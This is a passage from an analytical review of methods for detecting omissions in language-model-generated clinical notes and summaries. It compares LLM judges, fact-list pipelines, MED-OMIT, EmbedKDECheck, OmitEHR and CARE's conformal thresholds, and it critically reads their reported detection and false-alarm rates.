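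When judges passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, their explanations showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 49–77% of cases, depending on the scale. When they flagged an answer that clinicians considered complete, 50–81% of the complaints were about details that weren't essential. Judges therefore have trouble both noticing gaps and deciding which ones matter. Worked examples helped them notice gaps but made them worse at deciding which ones matter. On the three-point scale, the share of misses in which the judge showed no awareness fell from 77% to 50%, but the share in which it noticed the gap and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points.

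### Adding expert-informed features

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tried to give judges some of the knowledge they lack. They collected chatbots' replies to messages about mental health and had clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers label the errors. A reply contains an omission if, for example, it tells someone with thoughts of self-harm to talk to a friend but doesn't mention a crisis line or emergency services.

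The researchers had a language model rate each reply on several features instead of relying on one overall verdict. These features, chosen with experts' help, covered contradictions, invented names, factual accuracy, uncertain language and professional tone. A conventional machine-learning program then learned from the labeled replies how to combine these ratings with the judge's own scores.

The combined method detected 67% of hallucinations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o mini as a judge, but it also raised more false alarms. The gain for omissions was small, with the F1 score rising from about 0.59 to 0.637.

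That score is hard to interpret. The researchers present it as a result under realistic conditions, in which 3.7% of replies have an omission, but the published precision, recall and accuracy fit a test with equal numbers of sound and faulty replies. In such a test, a program that flagged every reply would score 0.667. The same figures imply that the method did help, cutting the false-alarm rate from about 57% to about a third while lowering the detection rate only from 67% to 63%. But if 3.7% of 1,000 replies had omissions, it would still raise about 23 correct alarms and more than 300 false ones.

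Two other results weaken the case for the features. On a public collection of 994 mental-health conversations, the plain judge classified 65% of replies correctly for omissions, compared with 61% for the combined method. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.70 on a balanced sample of the researchers' own data after seeing just two examples and without using any of the features.

The features probably helped more with hallucinations than with omissions because none of them specifies what a particular reply should contain, such as the number of a crisis line. A rating for invented names, however, can reveal a drug that doesn't exist.

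## Listing the source's facts and checking each one

To find omissions, a program can list the facts in the source and then ask a judge whether the generated text records each one. This gives the judge specific facts to search for, instead of telling it to look for "anything missing". The usual check for hallucinations works in the opposite direction, by taking statements from the generated text and looking for them in the source.

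For the wrist note that leaves out the penicillin reaction, the questions and answers might look like this:

| Fact from the conversation | Does the note record it? |
|---|---|
| The patient has pain in the right wrist. | Yes |
| The pain began on Monday. | Yes |
| The patient has no fever. | Yes |
| Penicillin gave the patient a rash in childhood. | No |
| The patient may have a sprain. | Yes |
| The doctor advised ibuprofen 400 mg. | Yes |
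| The patient should take it with food. | Yes |

To answer the fourth question, a model only has to search a short note for penicillin or a rash, and the clinician can see from the "no" what to add. But every fact on the list counts equally. If the note had omitted "with food" instead, the program would also have found one missing fact, so it needs a way to identify which missing facts matter.

### Weighting facts by their effect on the diagnosis

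Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, used fact lists to score summaries of what patients tell their doctors, the subjective part of a SOAP note. GPT-4 carries out each step:

1. It lists the facts in the conversation.
2. It decides whether the summary contains each fact. If the patient had "severe pain" and the summary says "pain", the fact counts as omitted.
3. It reads the conversation and writes a differential diagnosis, a list of up to ten conditions that might explain the symptoms.
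4. It grades each fact by how much its loss would change that list. An omitted fact adds 1 to the score if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

These grades could undervalue a fact that is the only clue to an unlikely disease. The program therefore also groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to, and gives each fact in a group of $n$ a weight of $1/n$. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so each gets 0.5, because a doctor who reads about one can still suspect inflammation. Eating iceberg lettuce would get 1 if it were the only sign of a *Listeria* infection. Each omitted fact counts at its highest weight:

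$$\text{MED-OMIT} = \sum_{f \in O} \max\left(i_f, u_f^{1}, \dots, u_f^{k}\right)$$

Here $O$ is the set of omitted facts, $i_f$ is the weight from fact $f$'s grade, and the $u_f$ terms are the weights from the groups $f$ belongs to.

In one consultation, a 49-year-old woman named Stephanie complained of tiredness and dizziness. GPT-4's summary left out five facts, which add up to a score of 1.8:

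| Omitted fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Her hemoglobin is low. | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced. | 0.5 |
| She has no shortness of breath or problems lying flat. | 0.1 |
| She went to Vermont to explore the mountains. | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the trip. | 0.1 |

Hemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, so a low level could explain the tiredness. The trip would matter more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread. The third weight is questionable because Stephanie has heart failure, and breathlessness when lying flat is a common sign that it is getting worse.

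Weighting by diagnosis also neglects facts that matter mainly for safety. The penicillin reaction doesn't help explain a sore wrist, so MED-OMIT would probably give it a weight of 0.1, the same as the cheeseburgers. But under the severity criteria of Fox and colleagues, a missing drug allergy is critical.

Three doctors reviewed GPT-4's decisions about 330 facts. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. The agreement may be inflated because the doctors saw some of GPT-4's answers before giving their own, and the article is inconsistent about which ones. For GPT-4's summaries, the omission scores didn't correlate significantly with ROUGE or BERTScore, which suggests that comparing a summary with a reference text is a poor way to measure omissions. But Schumacher and colleagues didn't test whether their score could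 distinguish notes with a known omission from complete ones.

### A pipeline that names the missing fact

Fox and colleagues did run that test, using the notes with planted omissions on which ordinary judges had done so badly. Their pipeline works in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 lists the clinically relevant facts in the transcript, with supporting evidence for each. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list.
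2. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or unnecessary in a note. This shortens the average list from about 39 facts to 38. It also grades each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, which could affect how hard it looks.
4. GPT-5.5 searches the note again for the facts marked absent. To restore one, it must quote the passage that contains it, and software confirms that the passage exists.
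5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The wrist note would fail at the last step because of the penicillin reaction. A note that left out only "with food" would probably pass. The fourth step seems unnecessary, since in one test it restored 79 of 299 facts but did not measurably change the results for whole notes.

The rule in the fifth step matters more. It detected 20.6% of 131 notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same answers into a coverage score and applying a cut-off detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average. Sound notes had an average score of 0.953, and notes with an omission averaged 0.929.

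On the full benchmark, the rule detected 24.6% of the 293 omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones, and it flagged 2.7% of sound notes. The researchers devised it after seeing the results for those 131 notes, which could have inflated its detection rate. But it detected 27.8% of the other 162 omissions, so this doesn't seem to have happened. When missing supporting facts also triggered an alarm, the detection rate rose to 59.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 35.7% because sound notes often leave such facts out.

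The list accounts for about a third of the improvement in detecting omissions, and checking each fact separately accounts for the rest. An ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when the researchers gave it the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. A simpler pipeline, without the second and fourth steps, answered a separate question about each fact and reached 0.786.

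### A single prompt with room to reason

The second method puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which was the winner from the first run of the prompt-writing program GEPA. The prompt instructs the model to make "a mental inventory of the clinically important facts" in the transcript and then check the note for each one. GEPA added that instruction by itself.

The prompt also includes a warning about facts that the note mentions only vaguely, for example when it includes "bloods requested" but not which disease the doctor suspects. The judge returns a score from 0 to 10. With a large allowance for reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave most sound notes a 10, so the researchers flagged every note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times on each note and took the majority verdict. This detected 36.9% of omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

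Fox and colleagues see the success of two separately developed methods as evidence that listing facts is what helps. The evidence is weaker for the single prompt, because a plain prompt that never mentioned a list had almost the same paired discrimination when given the same allowance for reasoning (0.670, compared with 0.669 for the single prompt). The researchers didn't test whether the plain prompt would also give sound notes a perfect score, so extra reasoning may explain much of the single prompt's success.

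The single prompt's one clear advantage is that it also finds hallucinations. Its paired discrimination on added or altered statements was 0.978, compared with 0.661 for the pipeline's coverage score. A note can include every fact from the conversation and still contain an invented finding, such as "wrist tender on examination", so a clinic using the pipeline would need a separate check for hallucinations.

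### What the two methods would do with 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes and 100 of them have an omission. At the benchmark rates, the methods would produce these results:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 25 | 37 |
| Omissions missed | 75 | 63 |
| False alarms | 24 | 56 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 50% | about 40% |
| Cost | $450 | $46 for one run, about $138 for three |

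The single prompt catches 12 more omissions than the pipeline but raises 32 more false alarms. Both methods do much better than the best ordinary GPT-5.4 judge, which would catch 8 omissions and raise 59 false alarms, but they still miss most omissions. The false-alarm figures are uncertain because they come from only 112 sound notes. The pipeline's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 68, and the single prompt's from 28 to 111.

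The single prompt's published price of 4.6 cents a note covers one run, but its 36.9% detection rate comes from the majority vote of three runs. Individual runs detected 38.6–41.0% of omissions with false-alarm rates of 6.2–9.8%, so a clinic paying for one run would catch slightly more omissions but might get more false alarms. The pipeline costs 45 cents a note, mostly for listing and grading the facts, which it does once per consultation. If several notes share a transcript, as in the benchmark, the cost falls to about 14 cents a note.

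An alarm from the pipeline is also quicker to act on because it identifies the missing fact, so the clinician can go straight to the list of allergies. The single prompt also includes an instruction to list problems, but the researchers evaluated only the score, and a clinician who sees only a score of 9 has to reread the whole note.

A better model reduces the pipeline's advantage. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the facts, the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions in a subset of the benchmark, compared with 16.5% for a Gemini judge with a single prompt at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

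### Whether the benchmark favors the pipeline

The researchers built the benchmark by having a model list the facts in each transcript and then deleting some of those facts from the notes. The pipeline also starts by using the same model to list the transcript's facts. It may therefore do well because its lists resemble the benchmark's, rather than because it is good at finding omissions that clinicians care about.

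Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler fact-list method did equally well, with a paired discrimination of 0.801, although it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts. They add that their fact extraction recovered nearly all the facts that people had written down for invented consultations, and that DeLucia and colleagues found similar weaknesses in ordinary judges on another task.

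The simpler method's results are good evidence that the pipeline's success doesn't depend on sharing a model with the benchmark. But the simpler method also lists facts, so its results can't show that the benchmark is fair to methods that don't list them. The work by DeLucia and colleagues supports the claim that ordinary judges do badly, but it isn't evidence that fact lists do well.

The researchers also cite a physician's review of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician judged whether each note contained a particular fact, without knowing which method had given which answer, and agreed with the pipeline all ten times. Among these notes, the ordinary judge had passed one that omitted an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and another that omitted a positive Murphy's sign, tenderness that suggests an inflamed gallbladder.

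The ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive than it sounds. The physician was an author of the study and was asked the question the pipeline is designed to answer. In two of the ten cases, the ordinary judge may have been right to flag the note for a different error. In six others, the pipeline had named the fact that the researchers deleted, so the physician's ruling mainly confirms that the deletion worked.

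The same physician also graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical and marked absent. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, the physician rated only one critical. After seeing the reasons for the grades, the physician accepted six as critical and rated the other four as supporting. The pipeline therefore seems to flag facts that belong in a note, but "critical" may overstate their importance.

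### Splitting a broad complaint

Narrower questions also help with complaints that combine several problems. In the experiment on misplaced content described earlier, Gupta and colleagues asked about one pair of sections at a time, for example whether a sentence in the patient's history contains a plan or a definitive diagnosis. This raised Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, from 0.30 to 0.72.

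About half of the flags that the broad question produced on unaltered notes were for content the researchers allow in the history, such as past illnesses. Without a stated rule, the model had applied its own standard for how a note should be organized.

Stating the rules accounts for much of the improvement. When the researchers gave the broad question the rules and examples from the narrow questions, its J rose to 0.62 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows J for three models after this change. In the last column, a note fails if it fails any narrow question.

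| Model | Broad question | Narrow questions, averaged | Narrow questions, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The narrow questions outperform the broad one by 0.19–0.26 when taken separately, but do worse than it with every model when combined, because each question adds its own false alarms. With Gemini, a narrow question flagged 18% of unaltered notes on average, but 47% of the notes received at least one flag from the narrow questions, compared with 38% from the broad question.

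Gupta and colleagues therefore conclude that the broad question is better for deciding whether a note needs attention, and the narrow ones for locating the problem. The broad question is also cheaper, at $5.90 per 1,000 notes compared with $24.71 for four narrow ones. A clinic could ask the broad question first and the narrow ones only about flagged notes, but the researchers didn't test this.

How the question is split also matters. Asking about one type of content at a time, such as test results anywhere outside the results section, still found most of the planted errors. But Gemini flagged an average of 67% of unaltered notes when asked these questions, and J was only 0.24.

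### Where fact lists fail

False alarms build up even faster when a program checks dozens of facts. The simpler fact-list method that Fox and colleagues cite in their defense listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them all. It flagged 99.0% of notes with an omission and 98.7% of sound notes. This is expected with such a long list, because even if each fact independently had a 93% chance of appearing in a sound note, all 62 would appear only about 1% of the time.

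The answers were still informative when the researchers turned them into a score and chose a suitable cut-off: the same method then detected 20.9% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. The pipeline avoids most false alarms by ignoring missing facts that aren't graded as critical, so it depends heavily on the grades.

Both methods also fail when a fact is missing from one section of the note but appears in another, as when the penicillin reaction is dropped from the list of allergies but remains in the plan. The answer to "Does the note record it?" is still yes, so the pipeline passes the note. The pipeline flagged none of the benchmark's 57 such notes. The single prompt flagged four, about the same share as for sound notes, but it flagged 53% of notes when the fact was completely gone.

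Fox and colleagues propose asking whether each fact appears in its proper section, much as Gupta and colleagues ask about particular sections. This might solve the problem, but Fox and colleagues have not tried it.

The most serious failure came with notes from commercial scribes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from their earlier audit, using the same cut-offs as on the benchmark. In that audit, language models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and no error in the other 174.

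| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

If 100 of 1,000 such notes had an omission, the pipeline would raise about 52 correct alarms and 202 false ones, and the single prompt would raise about 85 correct alarms and 398 false ones. Real notes leave out more than the benchmark notes do. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. The single prompt had given nearly every sound benchmark note a perfect 10, but it did not do so with the real notes.

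Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions, because the audit confirmed only errors that met a very strict standard. In 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline correctly flagged, it named the same missing fact as the audit, although the researchers matched the facts by shared wording, which is a rough test.

After the researchers chose a new cut-off using the real notes, the single prompt detected 32.2% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They didn't adjust the pipeline in the same way, so they haven't shown that it can keep false alarms below 10% on real notes.

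## Ranking omissions by importance and setting alarm thresholds

A hospital summary should leave out most of the record, so a checker that flags every missing sentence would raise far too many alarms. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare every sentence in the notes from 5,000 admissions with the summaries clinicians wrote for the same stays. The summaries stated 5.9% of the sentences directly and reflected another 30.5% indirectly. The other 63.5% had no counterpart, so such a checker would raise about 370 alarms per patient, even on clinicians' summaries.

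A usable detector needs thresholds for how important and how poorly covered a sentence must be before it raises an alarm. MED-OMIT judges importance by asking GPT-4 how much a fact would change the diagnosis. Other methods use the distance between words, the habits of past clinicians, or a language model's scores with statistically chosen thresholds.

### Distance from the summary

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, introduce EmbedKDECheck, which looks for source words that are far in meaning from everything in the summary. It turns each word into an embedding, simplifies the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and estimates how densely the summary's words fill the space around any point $x$:

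$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the positions of the summary's words and $K_h$ is a bell-shaped curve of width $h$. Each summary word adds a small hill to the landscape, and the density at a point is the average height of the hills there. The omission score of a source word compares its density with the lowest density at any word of the summary:

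$$\text{OM}(x) = \frac{\min_i \hat{f}(x_i)}{\hat{f}(x)}$$

Suppose the embeddings had only one dimension and the summary's words were at 0, 1 and 2, with $h$ equal to 1. A source word at 1.5 would score 0.83, and one at 5 would score about 150. A score above 1 means the source word is more isolated than any word in the summary. The summary's score is the highest score of any source word, and the program flags the summary if that score exceeds a threshold.

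In the researchers' example, the source describes a patient who had a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterward, but the summary mentions only surgery. "Hepatectomy" and "infection" get high scores, so the program can also show the reader what is missing.

However, distance is a poor measure of importance. In the MED-OMIT example, the patient's trip to the mountains of Vermont might well score higher than her low hemoglobin, because few words in a medical summary are close to "mountains". A missing dose could also go unnoticed if the summary contains other doses.

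We can't tell from the test data how much this matters. French privacy rules prevented the researchers from using real reports, so they had GPT-4 write variants of 50 lightly fictionalized ones, which produced 674 usable reports. GPT-4 then summarized each report twice, first from the full text and then with about half of the sentences randomly removed. The researchers reserved a fifth of these 1,348 summaries for testing. EmbedKDECheck detected 88% of the incomplete summaries in this test set, and 93% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete summaries, that implies it wrongly flagged about 7% of the complete ones. GPT-4, prompted to look for omissions, detected 99% of the incomplete summaries but wrongly flagged about 47% of the complete ones.

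These results are much better than those of Fox and colleagues' detectors, but the task was much easier because a summary based on half a report lacks whole topics, while Fox and colleagues' benchmark removes one fact. Oukelmoun and colleagues removed so much text because smaller cuts often produced minor omissions or none. EmbedKDECheck's clearest advantage is that it runs on an ordinary laptop processor, so a hospital can use it without sending records to an outside company. It could be an inexpensive way to catch badly truncated summaries, but nobody has shown that it would detect a missing allergy.

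### Learning importance from past summaries

Lin and colleagues' detector, OmitEHR, learns which information is important from what clinicians chose to include in summaries before language models were in wide use. To create the training labels, GPT-5-mini compares the notes with these summaries and marks a sentence as salient if the summary reflects it directly or indirectly. A much smaller model then learns to predict these labels from the sentence, its position, the type of note it comes from and the rest of the record.

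For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the record, and a large language model checks whether the generated summary covers each of the top 100. The program reports the ones that it doesn't:

$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \text{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0\}$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of source sentences, $\hat{B}$ is the generated summary, $f_{\text{sal}}$ is the predicted salience, and $f_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage label, where 0 means absent. $K$ is 100 in the experiments. In 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a quarter of the top 100 sentences were absent, or about 25 candidate omissions per summary.

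Checking a summary with OmitEHR takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 with GPT-5-mini or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same large model judge the importance of every sentence costs about six times as much. The difference grows with longer records because OmitEHR sends at most 100 sentences to the large model. Labeling all 5,000 admissions for training cost $678.

It is less clear that the small model, OmitEHR, judges importance better than GPT-5-mini. On 750 new admissions, OmitEHR separated salient sentences from others with an AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini had written the labels, and OmitEHR had trained on the same kind of labels. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled, OmitEHR scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini 0.857, a difference that could be due to chance.

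A blinded review gives better evidence for OmitEHR. For the same 25 summaries, two board-certified clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance, without knowing which method had produced each list.

| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
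| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top-ranked candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |

The two methods were about equally good at choosing a single candidate, but OmitEHR was better at filling a list of ten. The stricter count, which includes only candidates that both clinicians confirmed, is more convincing because the clinicians disagreed about 28% of OmitEHR's candidates. They usually rejected a candidate because it was unimportant, not because the summary already covered it.

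The absolute numbers may be too high. Every candidate came with a short explanation by another language model that was told, among other things, to describe what the summary didn't state. The reviewers also saw no deliberately unimportant sentences to test how readily they agreed. Both problems affected the two methods equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

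The review also can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, since nobody searched the full records for them. An average test admission had about 220 sentences labeled salient, and the 100 highest-ranked sentences contained only 52% of them. OmitEHR can't report a fact that appears only in lower-ranked sentences, though medical records are repetitive, so the same fact may also appear in a higher-ranked one.

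A more basic objection is that past summaries probably have omissions too, as did the clinician-written notes that Gupta and colleagues checked. If one doctor forgets to mention a drug reaction, thousands of other summaries will probably outweigh the mistake. But if most doctors at a hospital leave drug reactions out of this section, perhaps because they record them elsewhere, the model will learn to treat them as unimportant. It would then fail to flag the most common omissions.

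Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may lack important information, and they offer the blinded review as an independent check. The review shows that clinicians value much of what OmitEHR reports, but not whether the model has learned to rank some important facts too low. To test that, clinicians would need to look for important facts among the low-ranked sentences. The training data also come from internal medicine at one hospital, so another hospital or specialty would probably need to train its own version.

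### CARE's scores and the two risks it controls

OmitEHR's 100-sentence limit caps computation but doesn't guarantee finding any particular share of omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an acceptable share of missed errors and calculates how much a clinician must read to stay within it.

CARE uses GPT-5-mini to rate how well the source supports each summary sentence, how important each source sentence is, and how fully the summary covers it. The model makes each rating five times on a three-step scale of 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages the results. For example, three ratings of "essential" (1) and two of "relevant" (0.5) give an importance score of 0.8. CARE puts red flags on summary sentences with low support and blue flags on source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary.

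One consultation in the study concerns a 58-year-old man with heart failure who became short of breath while playing tennis. In this collection, a source sentence gets a blue flag if its importance is at least 0.15 and its absence score (1 minus coverage) is at least 0.05.

| What the speaker says | Importance | Absence | Blue flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor greets the patient. | 0 | 1 | No |
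| The patient sometimes eats salty food. | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| The patient has no vision problems. | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| He has recovered well from cataract and skin-cancer surgery. | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The summary leaves out the greeting, which is unimportant, and already includes the salty food, which is important. CARE flagged six of the conversation's 38 turns, including both turns labeled as omissions.

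Bedi and colleagues control two risks separately. The *hallucination risk* is the probability that a summary contains at least one unflagged hallucinated sentence. The *omission risk* is the average share of a summary's omissions that are unflagged, with a summary that has no omissions counted as zero. In their main experiments, they set a target of 15% for each risk as a moderate example rather than a clinical recommendation.

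### Choosing the hallucination threshold

To choose a threshold, CARE needs a set of *calibration documents* in which someone has already labeled the errors. GPT-5 supplies these labels. At each possible threshold, the program counts the summaries that would still have a hallucination without a flag. With $k$ such failures among $n$ documents, it chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

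where $\alpha$ is the target. The lowest acceptable threshold produces the fewest flags. With 100 calibration documents and a target of 15%, $k + 1$ can be at most 15.15, so at most 14 summaries may have an unflagged hallucination. In this invented example, CARE would choose 0.6:

| Flag sentences with support at or below | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23 | No |
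| 0.5 | 17 | No |
| 0.6 | 14 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 8 | Yes, but with more flags than necessary |

Fifteen failures in 100 is exactly 15%, but the rule wouldn't allow them because it also counts the next summary as a failure, which makes 16 in 101, or about 15.8%. It counts that summary as a failure because nobody knows yet whether it will be one. If the summary comes from the same population as the calibration documents, it is equally likely to be any of the 101, so its chance of being a failure is the share of failures among all 101.

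This method is *conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed for machine learning in general (*Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). It makes no assumptions about how good the scores are. If GPT-5-mini scored sentences at random, the rule would still hold, but CARE would have to flag nearly everything. In the study, CARE had to flag every sentence of every summary to meet the target when it used scores from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

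The method requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. CARE's hallucination rule meets this condition because extra flags never cause a hallucination to be missed. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the condition can sometimes be dropped if there are enough calibration documents for the number of thresholds tried.

The 15% is an average over possible sets of calibration documents as well as over new summaries. A hospital that draws 100 unusually easy documents could get a threshold that misses more than 15%.

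### Why the omission thresholds must be chosen together

A source sentence gets a blue flag only if it passes both the importance threshold and the absence threshold. Suppose a hospital sets the importance threshold so that 90 of 100 omissions pass it, then adds an absence threshold that seems reasonable because many flagged sentences are already in the summary. If the absence threshold rejects 25 of those 90 omissions, the hospital now misses 35 of the 100, but its original calculation included only the 10 rejected by the importance threshold.

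Bedi and colleagues tested this shortcut on five collections of documents. The average share of missed omissions ranged from 18.8% to 49.8%, always above the 15% target.

Using importance alone avoids the problem but creates more work. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) set an importance threshold for summaries made by copying sentences from the source. About 10% of the sentences in news articles were important, but even with the most efficient scores, they could delete only 30% of the text while keeping at least 80% of the important sentences in 80% of articles. When Bedi and colleagues adapted this approach to omissions, it flagged 57% of the sentences in consultations, compared with 29% for CARE, because it couldn't exclude important sentences that the summary already covered.

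CARE instead tests pairs of thresholds. Each threshold can take 21 values from 0 to 1, which makes 441 pairs. Choosing the pair that looks best on the calibration documents would be risky, because with so many candidates some will look good by luck. CARE therefore uses a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*:

1. Put the pairs in a fixed order before looking at the calibration results, starting with the pair that flags every source sentence.
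2. For each pair, assume that its true omission risk is above 15% and calculate a p-value, which limits how likely results this good would be under that assumption.
3. If the p-value is 5% or less, approve the pair and move on to the next. Otherwise stop.
4. Among the approved pairs, use the one that flags the fewest sentences.

The procedure can approve a bad pair only if the first bad pair in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many pairs there are. If CARE tested all 441 pairs without regard to order, a standard correction for multiple tests would require p-values below about 0.01%.

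The 5% limit also determines the minimum number of calibration documents. If a pair misses more than 15% of omissions on average, it must miss something in more than 15% of documents, because it can miss at most 100% of the omissions in any one document. The chance that it misses nothing in $n$ documents is therefore less than $0.85^n$. This bound is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19, so the minimum is 19. With fewer, even a perfect result can't rule out a bad pair, so CARE flags the whole source. Lowering the target from 15% to 5% would raise the minimum to 59 documents.

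Nineteen calibration documents is the minimum, but a hospital would want more, because more documents let CARE approve stricter thresholds and flag fewer sentences while still meeting the target. CARE flagged an average of 34 sentences per consultation with 25 documents and 16.5 with 75.

### How much clinicians would have to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets. CARE met both targets on average in every collection. It flagged 8–24% of summary sentences as possible hallucinations and caught 83–95% of the labeled hallucinations. The table shows the results for omissions.

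| Source material | Sentences per document | Sentences flagged | Labeled omissions recovered | Summaries with an omission still unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2 (26%) | 90.4% | 3% |
| Consultations (ACI-Bench) | 52 | 15 (29%) | 88.7% | 12% |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC-BHC) | 115 | 71 (62%) | 89.5% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 (72%) | 92.1% | 56% |
| Private discharge records | 359 | 236 (66%) | 90.9% | 94% |

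Recovering 89–92% of omissions would be a great improvement on the methods that Fox and colleagues tested, but with CARE the clinician would have to read 62–72% of the source for the three kinds of long document. Flagging 62% of sentences at random would recover about 62% of omissions, so the scores help, but they save little work. Clinicians in a later part of the study spent about eight seconds per source sentence. At that pace, 236 flagged sentences would take about half an hour.

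The last column shows that many summaries can have unflagged omissions even when the omission target is met. A target of 15% limits the average share of omissions missed. It doesn't mean that 85% of summaries will have no unflagged omissions, because a long record can have many omissions. In the private discharge records, CARE missed only 9% of the average summary's omissions, yet 94% of the summaries had at least one that it hadn't flagged. Every omission also counts equally, so the missed one could be a drug allergy. The method could give serious omissions more weight, but the researchers had no clinically validated weights to use.

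On long documents, the statistical guarantee causes only a small part of the extra reading. When the researchers dropped it and picked the pair of thresholds that looked most efficient, these documents needed only about 8% less reading. Most of the extra reading comes from scores that don't distinguish omissions clearly enough. On the short X-ray reports, the guarantee more than doubled the number of flags, but only from fewer than one per report to about two.

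Multiplying importance by absence and setting one threshold for the product is almost as efficient as choosing two thresholds. The single threshold flagged 30.5% of sentences in consultations, compared with CARE's 29.3%, and did better than CARE on X-rays and articles. The calibration must cover the complete rule for flagging a sentence, however simple that rule is.

CARE costs about $0.03 for a consultation, $0.08 for a set of hospital notes and $0.87 for a private discharge record. Most of the $0.87 goes to scoring importance, which OmitEHR does for a fraction of a cent. CARE's calibration works with any scores, so a hospital could in principle rank omissions with OmitEHR and set the alarm thresholds with CARE. Neither study tested this combination.

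### What changed when clinicians used the flags

Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries. They had CARE's flags for 37 of the 75 reviews and worked without them for the other 38. In each review, they marked important source sentences missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

| Result | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions marked by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
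| Omissions marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0%, which Bedi and colleagues call assisted coverage, includes omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician didn't mark, so it measures what the clinician had a chance to notice. The clinicians' own detection rate rose from 50.4% to 60.3%. All three improved, but the rise could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.08).

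The edited summaries don't show a benefit from CARE. When GPT-5 checked 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. The clinicians may have overlooked some of the flagged sentences or judged them too minor to add. The researchers didn't record whether the clinicians accepted or rejected each flag.

Only 17.7% of the omission flags pointed to a labeled omission, and by that standard the rest were false alarms. The rate for the clinicians' own marks was no better, at 15.2%. This suggests that the clinicians and GPT-5 used different criteria for what belongs in a summary, and that the labels can't fully determine which flags were useful.

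The study also used an earlier version of CARE, whose flags caught only 56.7% of the omissions, and all three clinicians were co-authors. It provides some evidence that flags direct attention to missing facts without slowing people down, but no evidence that they lead to better records.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

CARE limits the errors that GPT-5 labels as errors, so if those labels are wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the real errors. The tennis player's summary includes an instruction to schedule a follow-up appointment. The doctor doesn't seem to mention one in the conversation, and GPT-5-mini rated the sentence unsupported all five times. But GPT-5 had labeled it as supported, so CARE's flag counts as a false alarm in the study.

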